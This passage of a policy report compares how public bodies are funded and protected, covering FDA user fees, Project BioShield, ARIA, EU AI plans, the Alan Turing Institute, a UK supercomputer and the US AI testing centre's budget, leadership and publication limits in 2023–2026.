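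The legal authority for the fees lasts five years, but Congress must still approve their collection and spending in each year's appropriation act. The FDA can carry unspent fees forward, and the income has been steady enough to support a large permanent staff. In fiscal year 2012, fees supplied 52% of the budget for human drugs and paid for more than 2,000 employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* report on that year's renewal.

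Lester Crawford, then the FDA's deputy commissioner, told a House subcommittee that the median approval time for priority drugs fell from 13 months in fiscal year 1993 to six months in 2000, as *Prescription Drug User Fee Act up for reauthorization* reported. This is a better measure than the drop from 29 months to six, because the 29-month figure also covered ordinary drugs. The fees probably caused much of the improvement, since they paid for reviewers and came with deadlines. But no similar agency went without fees over the same years, so nobody can separate the effect of the money from that of the deadlines. The same sum from taxpayers, with the same deadlines, might have worked just as well.

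Critics argue that the FDA sped up drug reviews at the expense of safety. Their main evidence, according to Vogt and Randall's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002), is that companies had to recall some drugs soon after approval. The FDA maintains in its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports* that reviews became faster without compromising the legal standards for safety and effectiveness. Early recalls don't settle the matter, because if the United States approves a drug sooner than other countries, American patients will be the first to suffer side effects that no trial was large enough to detect, even if the FDA reviewed the drug perfectly. The critics would have a stronger case if they showed that drugs approved under the fee system cause more harm than similar drugs approved before it.

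Industry could also gain influence through the talks to renew the fee law. This is more plausible than fees swaying individual approvals, because a company pays the same application fee whatever the FDA decides. The FDA would lose half its drug-review budget if the law lapsed, so it has a strong reason to reach an agreement, and the companies negotiating with it know this. Renewal laws have gone well beyond fees, changing the evidence required for approval and the rules for faster approval. The 2017 law had eight further titles, on subjects from medical devices to medicines for children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2018).

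Patient groups and members of Congress also wanted some of these changes, so their inclusion in the laws doesn't prove that industry imposed them. Still, the case that fees give companies influence over policy is stronger than the case that fees buy approvals. The risk of such influence would be greater for an industry-funded AI testing body, because a few developers would supply nearly all its money and any one of them could disrupt the renewal of its funding.

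### A ten-year fund for medical countermeasures

Few private customers want a treatment for anthrax or a new smallpox vaccine, so the government is almost the only buyer. A company could spend years developing such a product and then find that Congress had lost interest, or that officials would pay only a low price because the company had nobody else to sell to. President George W. Bush's administration set up Project BioShield after the attacks of 2001 to make the government's promise to buy these products more credible.

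Congress gave Project BioShield an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion for fiscal years 2004 to 2013. The health department could commit no more than $3.4 billion of it in the first five years, according to *Project BioShield Funding*, and the president had to approve each purchase, a power he delegated to the White House budget office. A separate law in 2004 relaxed the usual purchasing rules. The fund therefore had long-term money and some operating freedom, but no board or director of its own to defend it.

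The first contract showed that a promise to buy a finished product is little help to a company that runs out of money or expertise halfway through development. In November 2004 the department agreed to pay a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). This was about a sixth of the whole fund. VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006 without receiving any doses. In the same month a new law created an agency, BARDA, to support companies midway through development.

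Other purchases went better. By about 2011 the department had committed roughly $2.5 billion to countermeasures against anthrax, botulism, radiation and smallpox, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. These products had few other buyers, so some of them probably wouldn't exist without the fund. Their value is hard to measure because most are meant for attacks that haven't happened.

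Congress took back a growing share of the money, by cancelling it or moving it to other programmes. The figures below come from Congressional Research Service reports, including those of August 2009, February 2011 and June 2014.

| Date | Amount removed | Share of the original fund |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | About $0.4 billion | 8% |
| February 2011 | About $1.1 billion | 20% |
| End of fiscal year 2011 | $1.46 billion | 26% |
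| Final total | $2.29 billion | 41% |

In the fund's first two years, Congress cancelled only about $25 million. More than four-fifths of the losses came after August 2009, when a new president and a different majority in Congress were in power and a large balance was still unspent because the products weren't ready. The limit on early spending had added to that balance. A company that expected to deliver in 2013 had much less reason to rely on the promised money than one that expected to deliver in 2005.

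Some of the transferred money paid for the advanced development of countermeasures, the stage at which VaxGen had failed, so "diverted" is too harsh a word for it. Other transfers went to pandemic flu preparations and basic biomedical research, which were further from the original purpose. If Congress had been unable to move any money, the programme might have kept paying for finished products while too few companies managed to complete them.

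The ten-year fund ended in September 2013. Congress authorised $2.8 billion for the next five years but voted the money annually, starting with $255 million for fiscal year 2014. That was less than half the original fund's average of $559 million a year, and below the $330 million a year that remained after the transfers. The annual sum had risen to $710 million by fiscal year 2018. But because Congress voted the money each year, a company planning a vaccine in 2014 couldn't know that the larger sum would be available in 2018, when it might have had something to sell.

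### The Advanced Research and Invention Agency

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure. Marks & Clerk's *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light* describes it as a British version of DARPA, the US defence research agency. ARIA has unusually explicit protection against closure. Section 8 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets a minister dissolve it by regulation, but not until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. Even then, the minister must consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament.

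ARIA didn't legally exist until 25 January 2023, eleven months into its protected decade. The clause also restrains only ministers, so Parliament could still repeal the whole Act at any time. The clause would delay a closure, prompt a public debate and cause some embarrassment for a government that had not promised to close the agency.

ARIA's funding is much less secure. Section 4 allows the minister to make grants to ARIA but doesn't require any or set a minimum. The minister can attach conditions to a grant, including repayment. The government initially promised at least £800 million over four years, but that was a spending decision outside the Act. Funding after that depends on later spending reviews. A future government could leave ARIA legally intact until 2032 but give it almost nothing to spend, which is close to what Congress did to OTA.

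ARIA has more freedom in its daily work. It can award prizes, form and invest in companies, and borrow money. The Act allows it to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but will probably fail, which protects its staff from the complaint that a failed project misused public money. The chair appoints the executives, and the minister can block an appointment only on grounds of national security. The UK Parliament also amended the public procurement rules to benefit ARIA and exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from most public bodies.

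Some of this freedom depends on ministers' restraint. The minister appoints the chair and can remove them on any grounds the minister "considers appropriate". The minister must also consent to staff pay, so ARIA can't simply match private salaries. ARIA has to publish audited accounts and an annual report, but it is exempt from freedom of information law, so outsiders can't use that law to find out why it chose one project over another.

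It is too early to judge ARIA's research, because the agency is less than four years old and expects most of its projects to fail. If it backs 20 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of a breakthrough, there is a 36% chance that none succeeds, even if ARIA chose them all well. Observers can already check simpler things, such as how quickly it hires, how long it takes to award a grant and whether it stops weak projects. The ten-year clause is untested, because no government has yet tried to close the agency.

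### Permanence without money, and money without permanence

| Body or fund | Legal permanence | Secure money | Operating freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Only Congress can abolish it | No, it depends on a yearly appropriation | Publishes and deals with Congress freely, but a hiring freeze cut its staff |
| FDA drug-review fees | The fee law expires every five years | Mostly, with a yearly vote on collecting and spending the fees | Goals agreed with industry set review times |
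| BioShield fund | No separate body to protect | Ten years in law, but Congress removed 41% | Easier purchasing rules, with White House approval |
| ARIA | Ministers can't dissolve it before February 2032 | An initial promise of four years, outside the Act | Wide choice of projects, but ministers control pay and can remove the chair |

A body can also have operating freedom without a protected mandate or multi-year money. A minister could set up a team with special pay rules and the freedom to choose its projects, but give it only one year's money and no statute. Such a team might start work faster than any of the four in the table, but the next minister could close it quickly.

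A government that wants to weaken a body will use whichever route the law leaves open. Section 8 of ARIA's Act would not have helped the safety board in 1971, when the pressure came through the choice of its senior staff. The board's right to send its budget straight to Congress would not have protected the BioShield money, because Congress itself took it. The drafters of a law for an AI body would therefore have to decide which threat worries them most. An office that expects ministers to hold back its findings needs a right to publish. If the more likely problem is that researchers refuse to join because their posts may disappear, several years of salary funding would help more.

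Legislators have kept some control in every case. Secure money weakens the yearly check on an agency, so Congress attached performance goals to the drug fees and required White House approval for BioShield purchases. A ban on closure would do the most harm if the body became useless. Duties to publish and to respond are safer because they would do almost no harm if the body turned out to be mediocre.

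Political support may matter more than any of these clauses. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2013, the NTSB's appropriation rose by a third before adjusting for inflation, from $73.1 million to $97.0 million, although Congress could have cut it in any year. Over the same decade, Congress took back two-fifths of the money it had promised BioShield in advance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an unspent balance of billions is more tempting to cut than the payroll of a few hundred investigators. But plane crashes also created public demand for the NTSB's reports, and there was no similar demand for BioShield's stockpile.

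## Audits and reviews of public AI research programmes

Governments funded AI research long before any of them opened an office to test AI. Official auditors and expert panels have examined several of these research programmes, including the EU's two AI plans, the UK's national AI institute, and a British supercomputer that one government announced and the next cancelled, then revived.

Auditors check what happened against a promise or a rule. This works well for dates, sums and paperwork, such as whether a laboratory opened on time or a committee had written terms of reference. It works much less well for causes, because auditors can't compare the programme that ran with the same programme under another design. They can be certain that two committees didn't talk to each other and that investment lagged behind America's, and still have to guess whether the first caused the second. Auditors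 also rarely question the goal itself, so a programme that funded the wrong kind of AI could get a clean report if it was on time and within budget.

### The EU's AI plans

National governments are mainly responsible for AI policy in Europe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can coordinate and support their work but can't order them to spend money. In December 2018 it adopted a Coordinated Plan on AI with 60 measures, 43 for itself and 17 for the member states. A second plan followed in 2021.

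In special report 08/2024, *EU Artificial intelligence ambition*, the European Court of Auditors examined how the Commission coordinated these plans from 2018 to 2023 and funded AI research from 2014 to 2022. The auditors read the Commission's files, interviewed its officials and surveyed the 27 national authorities in charge of AI policy, 20 of which replied. They also sampled ten finished research projects and visited four of the teams. They didn't cover training and skills or assess the text of the AI Act.

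The plans' main targets were a total of €20 billion in public and private AI investment from 2018 to 2020, and €20 billion a year over the following decade. The auditors found no documented reasoning behind these sums and no agreed way to measure them. The plans set no targets for results. Investment from 2018 to 2020 exceeded the target, but the gap between American and EU investment more than doubled over the same period, so officials could report meeting the target while the EU fell further behind.

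The auditors concluded that EU and national measures "were not effectively coordinated". The only body coordinating the plans was an expert group of national officials, which had no comprehensive mandate or terms of reference. Apart from some infrastructure projects, the group didn't discuss the research agenda, although research received the largest share of public support. It also didn't coordinate with a second expert group, which was working on digital research strategy for the EU's main research programme. Only nine of the 20 authorities surveyed had set multi-year targets for public AI spending, so the Commission couldn't work out what each country would contribute.

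Management within the Commission was just as scattered. Two departments, the research centre, several executive agencies and a number of partnerships all managed AI funds, but no body or committee coordinated how they planned, ran or evaluated projects. As a result, the EU paid for three separate classifications of AI types. These must have cost little compared with the more than one billion euros of AI grants, so they are better evidence that nobody was checking for overlap than of large waste.

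This is weak coordination in the sense defined earlier, but it may not explain the investment gap. American technology companies were spending their own money, and no EU committee could have changed that. The auditors also judged coordination partly against a US plan for shared AI research facilities under a single agency. That comparison favours the US because the plan had not yet faced the delays that can arise when a programme is carried out.

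The EU's delays show a risk of multi-year funding. The programmes in a seven-year budget all restart together, so a late start holds up every one of them. The EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027 didn't become law until April 2021, so the Commission signed very few AI grants that year. The auditors put AI research spending in 2021 and 2022 at €1.4 billion, 30% below the €2 billion target. The separate programme that pays for AI test sites also started late. The 2018 plan had foreseen €1.5 billion for these sites, but the Commission had committed only €110.8 million by the time of the audit.

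The European Commission disputed the auditors' figure of €1.4 billion and put the total above €3 billion. The auditors counted signed grants whose titles contained terms such as "machine learning", which would miss a project that used a neural network to predict floods but didn't mention it in the title. The Commission counted money in its calls for proposals and tagged AI in every part of the research programme, which would include projects where AI played a minor role and money that nobody had yet received. Without a shared definition of AI spending, there is no way to say which figure was right.

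Some of the auditors' other findings rest on very little data. Only five of the ten sampled grants had a clause letting the EU object if the results moved abroad, and with so few projects, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. In one project on cyber security for driverless cars, the team's plan for using its results grew from about eight pages to 117, but no commercial product followed.

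The European Commission published its replies alongside the audit.

| What the auditors found | How the Commission replied |
|---|---|
| Investment targets had no clear basis, and the Commission never updated them | Accepted. The 2018 target could no longer serve as a benchmark |
| Nobody had agreed what each country would contribute | Rejected national targets, which might make countries duplicate work in popular fields. Noted that 23 governments had adopted AI strategies |
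| Little capital reached AI start-ups. The EU's innovation fund had paid them €43.8 million by the end of 2022 | Rejected a study of a dedicated scheme. The fund had a difficult start but sped up in 2023, and grants should count too |
| Test sites and advice centres opened late, with no body to coordinate them | Accepted a single access point for small firms. The facilities were fully operational by March 2024 |
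| The Commission didn't track AI money or results consistently across the budget | Rejected wider tracking and AI-specific targets as a burden, and because AI changes too fast for fixed indicators |
| Few checks on whether anyone used the research afterwards | Accepted |

The Commission's objection to national targets is partly convincing, because if 27 governments each had to reach a spending total, many would probably choose the same fashionable subject. But the EU-wide totals it preferred have a similar weakness, since Spanish officials could not learn from either kind of target that Germany was already funding the same project. The Commission's rejection of AI-specific indicators is less convincing. Indicators do go out of date, but the Commission could revise them, and it had just used its own tagging of AI grants to dispute the auditors' figure.

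Since the audit, the Commission has set up the EU AI Office, in February 2024, and promised that it would strengthen coordination. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, which again combines public and private money. The plan earmarks €20 billion for a few very large computing centres, which auditors will be able to count. The auditors' deadline for the single access point passed in mid-2026. It will be harder to tell whether research is better coordinated, because the Commission rejected the measures that would have shown it.

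### The Alan Turing Institute

In its 2014 Budget, the UK government promised £42 million over five years for a national data science institute, the Alan Turing Institute. It asked the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research across many fields, to set up the institute. EPSRC held a competition and chose five universities as founding partners: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London. The institute opened in 2015 and was largely run by universities. In 2017, the government asked it to cover AI as well.

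The policy writer Alex Chalmers, in *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), traced most of the institute's later problems to this arrangement. Chalmers interviewed current and former staff, academics, research funders and civil servants, nearly all anonymously. Academics who joined kept their university posts and often worked at the institute no more than a couple of days a week. One former employee described colleagues as "a set of sole traders" with little reason to work together. The founding universities held most of the board seats, could veto decisions and also received grants from the institute. In 2019 the five founders paid in £5 million and got back £9.8 million, while newer partners paid in £8 million and got back less than £4 million.

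Chalmers calls this a profit, but that is too strong, because a university has to spend a grant on the research. The difference between the two groups is harder to excuse, since the founders received nearly £2 for every pound they paid in and the newcomers less than 50 pence. The strength of the founders' research might explain some of that difference, but the institute would have struggled to show this credibly because its board members were also its main suppliers.

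In EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), a panel of outside experts reached a similar view of the institute's governance. Unlike most auditors, the panel could judge the quality of the science. Its weakness was its ties to EPSRC, which had commissioned it, advised it and provided its secretariat, but had also designed much of what the panel was reviewing. The panel said the governance structure hindered the institute's national role and wanted a broader board on which no member had a veto. It also found that financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all its public money.

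Yet the same panel saw "strong evidence" of high-quality research. It praised a project with the national air traffic service to develop the first AI system capable of controlling a section of airspace in live trials, and a joint laboratory with the Royal Statistical Society that answered government questions about Covid-19. One of Chalmers's sources, a former government insider, however, remembered an 18-month wait for Covid analysis that a competent team could have done in one month. Both accounts may be accurate, since they probably concern different projects, and the panel agreed that the institute's internal structures kept it from answering some government requests quickly.

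The way the institute was funded made it harder for it to choose its own direction. EPSRC's core grant of £15 million a year paid for rent, computers, finance staff and other running costs, but only part of the research. Many separate sources, including companies, funded the rest. Chalmers lists work on fraud detection with Accenture, on flight demand with British Airways and on game recommendations for Samsung. The panel recommended at least the same core funding for another five years so that the institute could plan, provided it reformed its governance and produced clear strategic, business and financial plans. By March 2024 the institute had rewritten its constitutional documents.

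The most serious criticism of the institute is that it was slow to see the importance of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. According to Chalmers, its output didn't mention them until early 2023, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Turing 2.0* (2023), a 66-page strategy, mentioned them once. Senior researchers at the institute replied that the models had surprised the whole world. Chalmers pointed out that a widely read industry report had covered them in 2019, the year national newspapers reported OpenAI's decision to hold back its GPT-2 model. A national AI institute should notice a technology before newspapers cover it, or soon afterwards, although the researchers are right that the models became useful quickly enough to surprise many people who had followed them closely.

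The institute's design can't be the whole explanation, because others made the same mistake. Chalmers notes that the government's AI Council, a separate body, left language models out of its 2021 roadmap. Many senior British academics doubted that the underlying methods would keep improving with scale. A body that borrowed its staff from universities would have shared those doubts, but a free-standing institute that hired the same people full time might have shared them too.

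The best evidence that design matters comes from inside the institute. Its defence and security programme had its own team and research agenda, operated independently, and worked closely with industry and the intelligence agencies. Chalmers considered it the institute's clear strength, and the 2024 panel also praised the programme's policy centre. Comparing the programme with the rest of the institute rules out some other explanations for its success, such as the institute's name and location. But the programme also had clients who knew what they wanted, which may explain some of that success.

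According to Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*, scores of staff at the Alan Turing Institute wrote a letter in December 2024 saying they had lost confidence in its leadership, and by early 2025 the institute planned to close or offload almost a quarter of its 101 projects. The chief executive, Jean Innes, argued that the institute, which was founded for data science, needed to modernise because of advances in AI.

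In July 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's board proposing that the institute concentrate on national security, defence and "sovereign capability", as the science minister told Parliament in a written answer (Vallance, 2025). Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). In August the institute agreed to do more defence work, but insisted that it could innovate on a level that individual universities couldn't. Its head, Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September (Times Higher Education, *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, 2025). Within days Kyle moved to another post in a reshuffle. The institute closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that didn't fit the new direction, according to Computer Weekly's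 *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*.

The 2024 panel judged three themes, defence, the environment and health, appropriate for the next five years, but that plan lasted about fifteen months after the review came out. The promise of long-term funding didn't prevent the change, because a body that depends on a minister's goodwill has to take a threat to its funding seriously, whatever the terms of its grant. The institute now has something closer to a dedicated mandate, but it came from a minister's letter, and a later minister could change it the same way.

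People who agreed that the institute was failing disagreed about how to fix it. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted the government to dismantle it and start again, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that others feared the turn towards defence would damage Britain's wider ambitions in AI. In an August 2025 article for UnHerd, Chalmers blamed the government of 2010 to 2015 more than Kyle or the institute's managers, because it had handed science policy to universities and research councils instead of building its own capabilities.

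In April 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, published the results of a further review. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel again found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and the return of outside scientific advice. It also told the institute to agree a framework for measuring value for money with EPSRC. Eleven years after the institute opened, its funder still had no agreed way of deciding whether it was worth the cost, so any judgement of its value is partly subjective. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress".

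### The cancelled supercomputer

Britain's main national supercomputer for researchers, ARCHER2, is at the University of Edinburgh. In 2023 the Conservative government chose the university to host an exascale machine, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, about 50 times as many as ARCHER2. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped the £800 million project, arguing that the Conservatives had announced it without setting the money aside. Labour revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

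Robertson Construction began work on the site of the £750m national supercomputer in June 2026, according to BDC Magazine's *Supercomputer Construction Begins on Landmark £750m National Research Facility* (2026). It completed the frame by late September, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) from EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run the machine. The builders expect to finish the building by the end of 2027, and researchers should be able to use the computer from about spring 2028, according to LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer*. Nobody has chosen the computer itself yet. The purchase was still under way, and the full details would depend on it, according to EPCC's autumn newsletter (2026).

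The clearest effect of the reversal is delay. The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) examined how the science department and UKRI manage such projects. The NAO expected ARCHER2 to close 13 months before its replacement could start, according to Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*. The replacement project was cancelled for about ten months. Without that interruption, and with the rest of the schedule unchanged, the gap would have been about three months. This is a rough estimate, because a cancelled project also loses staff and suppliers, and an uninterrupted one might have been late for other reasons. UKRI believes it can limit the gap's effect on researchers.

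The cost of the gap is much harder to estimate. The consultancy London Economics estimated that ARCHER2 had produced £8 of benefits for every £1 invested, or more than £4.2 billion in all, according to ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University*. Applying that return to the 13 missing months would exaggerate the loss, because some researchers will find time on other machines and others will run their calculations later. The new budget is £50 million lower than the old one, but the difference is not necessarily a saving, as the two machines may differ in what they include.

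The National Audit Office found that until recently Britain had no overall strategy for replacing its supercomputers, and that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) had fixed project budgets before anyone understood the costs. Between November 2023 and July 2025, UKRI's projects couldn't bring spending forward even when others were running late, which left £18 million unspent. That is less than 1% of the £2.04 billion that the 30 projects in UKRI's infrastructure fund are expected to cost, but it shows how multi-year plans can fail when the rules fix how much projects can spend each year.

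### Scale and design

Better design alone would not now enable any of these bodies to match the leading developers at building frontier models. Meta spent about $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, or roughly £750 million every five days. Edinburgh has to build its machine and run it for five years with the same £750 million. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, its largest single area of investment, according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, but Meta would spend that in less than a fortnight at its 2025 rate.

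Better design can do little to close a gap like this, as a simple calculation shows. If output grows with the square root of spending, as it did with staff in the earlier example of a host agency, a company that spends 100 times as much as a public laboratory produces ten times as much. If a better design doubled the laboratory's output at no extra cost, the company would still produce five times as much. The laboratory would have to become ten times as productive to catch up, and none of the studies of agency design found an effect close to that size.

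Design could have made more difference a few years earlier. One widely quoted estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, at under $5 million. The Turing's core grant of £15 million a year is about four times that, although part of the grant already went on rent and the estimate excludes salaries and failed experiments. Even so, for a year or two, a public institute with full-time staff, a clear mandate and time on a national supercomputer could probably have trained a model close to the frontier. It would then have needed far more money to train the next one. This is part of the appeal of pooling resources in a much larger laboratory, such as the "Cern for AI" that Tony Blair and William Hague proposed as a replacement for the Turing, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023).

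Lack of money does little to excuse some of the other failures. Noticing language models in 2019 would have taken a few well-informed people and a director who listened to them. Agreeing on one classification of AI would have cost less than paying for three. Public bodies can also do useful work on models that others have paid to build, by testing them or advising ministers about them. This work is limited mainly by skilled staff and access.

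In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a senior scientist to work on British language models, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). Leading AI companies pay far more. Public researchers also increasingly rely on these companies for access to models. The UK's autumn 2026 budget included £165 million for research on AI and biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The credits probably cost the companies much less than their stated value. They are still worth having, but a government that accepts them would be wise to agree in advance what happens to its access if its researchers publish something the companies dislike.

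## The US testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre began with all three alleged faults. It was a new office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency founded in 1901. It depended on yearly appropriations, and security agencies and the White House worked on the same subject. Yet much of what went wrong there in 2026 came from disputes inside the Trump administration that a better design might not have prevented.

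### Names, missions and legal position

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024 and its first $10 million came in March, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The U.S. Department of Commerce gave the centre six duties:

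- help to write security guidelines and voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons
- compare the abilities of American and foreign systems
- look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' models
- develop tests with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies
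- oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology

The last duty is hard to reconcile with the second, because the centre has to look for dangerous faults in American companies' products while defending the same companies abroad. Carrigan found that competing mandates of this kind are associated with poor performance. Otherwise, the change was smaller than Lutnick's language suggested, and Executive Gov reported at the time that the new body's responsibilities would be similar to the old one's.

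The second renaming changed even less. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026, and the centre had its present name by 12 October. The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre is almost certainly still part of NIST, whatever its informal links to the White House, although reports differ. In November 2026 ABC News called it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the same article said that the head of its "parent institute" was also its acting director. On 24 November NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in the name of "NIST CAISSI", and in early December NIST's news page still referred to "NIST's Center".

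NIST has a statutory basis. A Commerce Department order describes it as a primary operating unit with a presidentially appointed, Senate-confirmed director who reports to the Secretary. The centre has no statutory basis of its own, although a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

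### Money and staff

The centre received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that some accounts give $15 million for 2026 because they include $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer upgrades, and made up a third of the centre's money in 2026.

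The yearly budget also arrived late. Fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, but the government was still running on a stopgap law in January, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Gates and Szakal (2026) told NIST's advisers in *NIST Budget Update* that on 27 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, officials elsewhere in the executive branch were still reviewing the agency's plan for spending the money. Other agencies described similar delays to the GAO, but there is no public record of the centre losing a test or a hire because of this one.

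The centre's managers have little reason to rush purchases in September, as agencies on annual budgets often do. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows the agency carrying $81 million of unspent laboratory money from fiscal 2025 into 2026, with none expiring. The managers' difficulty is that they don't know how much they will receive next year.

Lack of money may not have been the only constraint. The same document shows that in fiscal 2025 NIST committed 75% of the $51 million it had for AI, compared with 97% of its money for quantum science. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how much of the uncommitted money was the centre's. The year also included a change of president and the centre's first reorganisation, either of which could have delayed contracts.

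For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget.

| | Without the increase | With the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Centre's budget, fiscal 2027 | $11 million | $27 million |
| New posts | None | 34 |
| Published model reports, 2027 | 4 | 8 |
| Published model reports, 2029 | 5 | 12 |

This was the only programme increase in NIST's request. The administration proposed cutting quantum science by 32%, biotechnology by 35%, and basic measurement research, NIST's oldest work, by $53 million. NIST's older mission therefore did not take priority over AI in this budget request. But the request reflects the president's priorities as well as NIST's, so it doesn't show that NIST's managers preferred AI.

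Pay and benefits would take less than a third of the extra $16 million. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, other services, equipment and running costs. Theory suggests that promising several years' salaries is the safest kind of multi-year funding for a field that changes this fast, but it would still leave most of the planned expansion to yearly votes.

Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill with a 31% cut to a group of science agencies that includes NIST, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee was still drafting its bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. A summary by the committee's Republican majority, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control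 agency, which is about 40 times the testing centre's latest appropriation.

The stopgap provides no extra money for the 34 posts. NIST had planned for them to stand empty for 13 weeks of the first year while it recruited. By 11 December, ten of those weeks will have passed under the stopgap before recruitment can properly start.

The centre's exact staff numbers are hard to determine. All of NIST's AI programmes together had 93 permanent posts in fiscal 2026, so the centre had fewer, not counting staff on loan. Most of the scientists in the 2027 request would earn about $144,000 and the senior ones about $169,000. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre needed more money to attract testing experts for "tours of duty" in government.

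NIST's staffing figures for fiscal 2025 don't support the claim that a general-purpose agency neglects its AI posts. The agency had 81 authorised AI posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time workers in them, or 83%. The rest of its laboratory programmes were also at 83% (2,151 out of 2,594). If NIST had favoured its older work when filling vacancies, the AI figure should have been lower. This is only a rough test, because the data cover a single year for the whole agency and don't show whether the AI posts went to weaker candidates.

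### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the department appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to lead the centre. The White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials acted after realising that he had worked at Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time.

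His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). That may be true, but after three months the department still had no successor ready.

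Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, so Raman was running both the government's main civilian testing office and an agency with about 2,700 posts. As the centre's host, NIST could supply a Senate-confirmed leader immediately, but he could give the centre only part of his time.

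There was more continuity below the top. In July the centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had previously led work on alignment (making models do what people intend) at OpenAI. Transformer reported that many people considered the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington.

### Testing and publication

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about four every three months since the centre was announced. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies could take part through a taskforce the centre convened.

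The announcement also covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the White House told the centre to take the announcement down while an executive order on AI was being completed. In June, after President Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented it.

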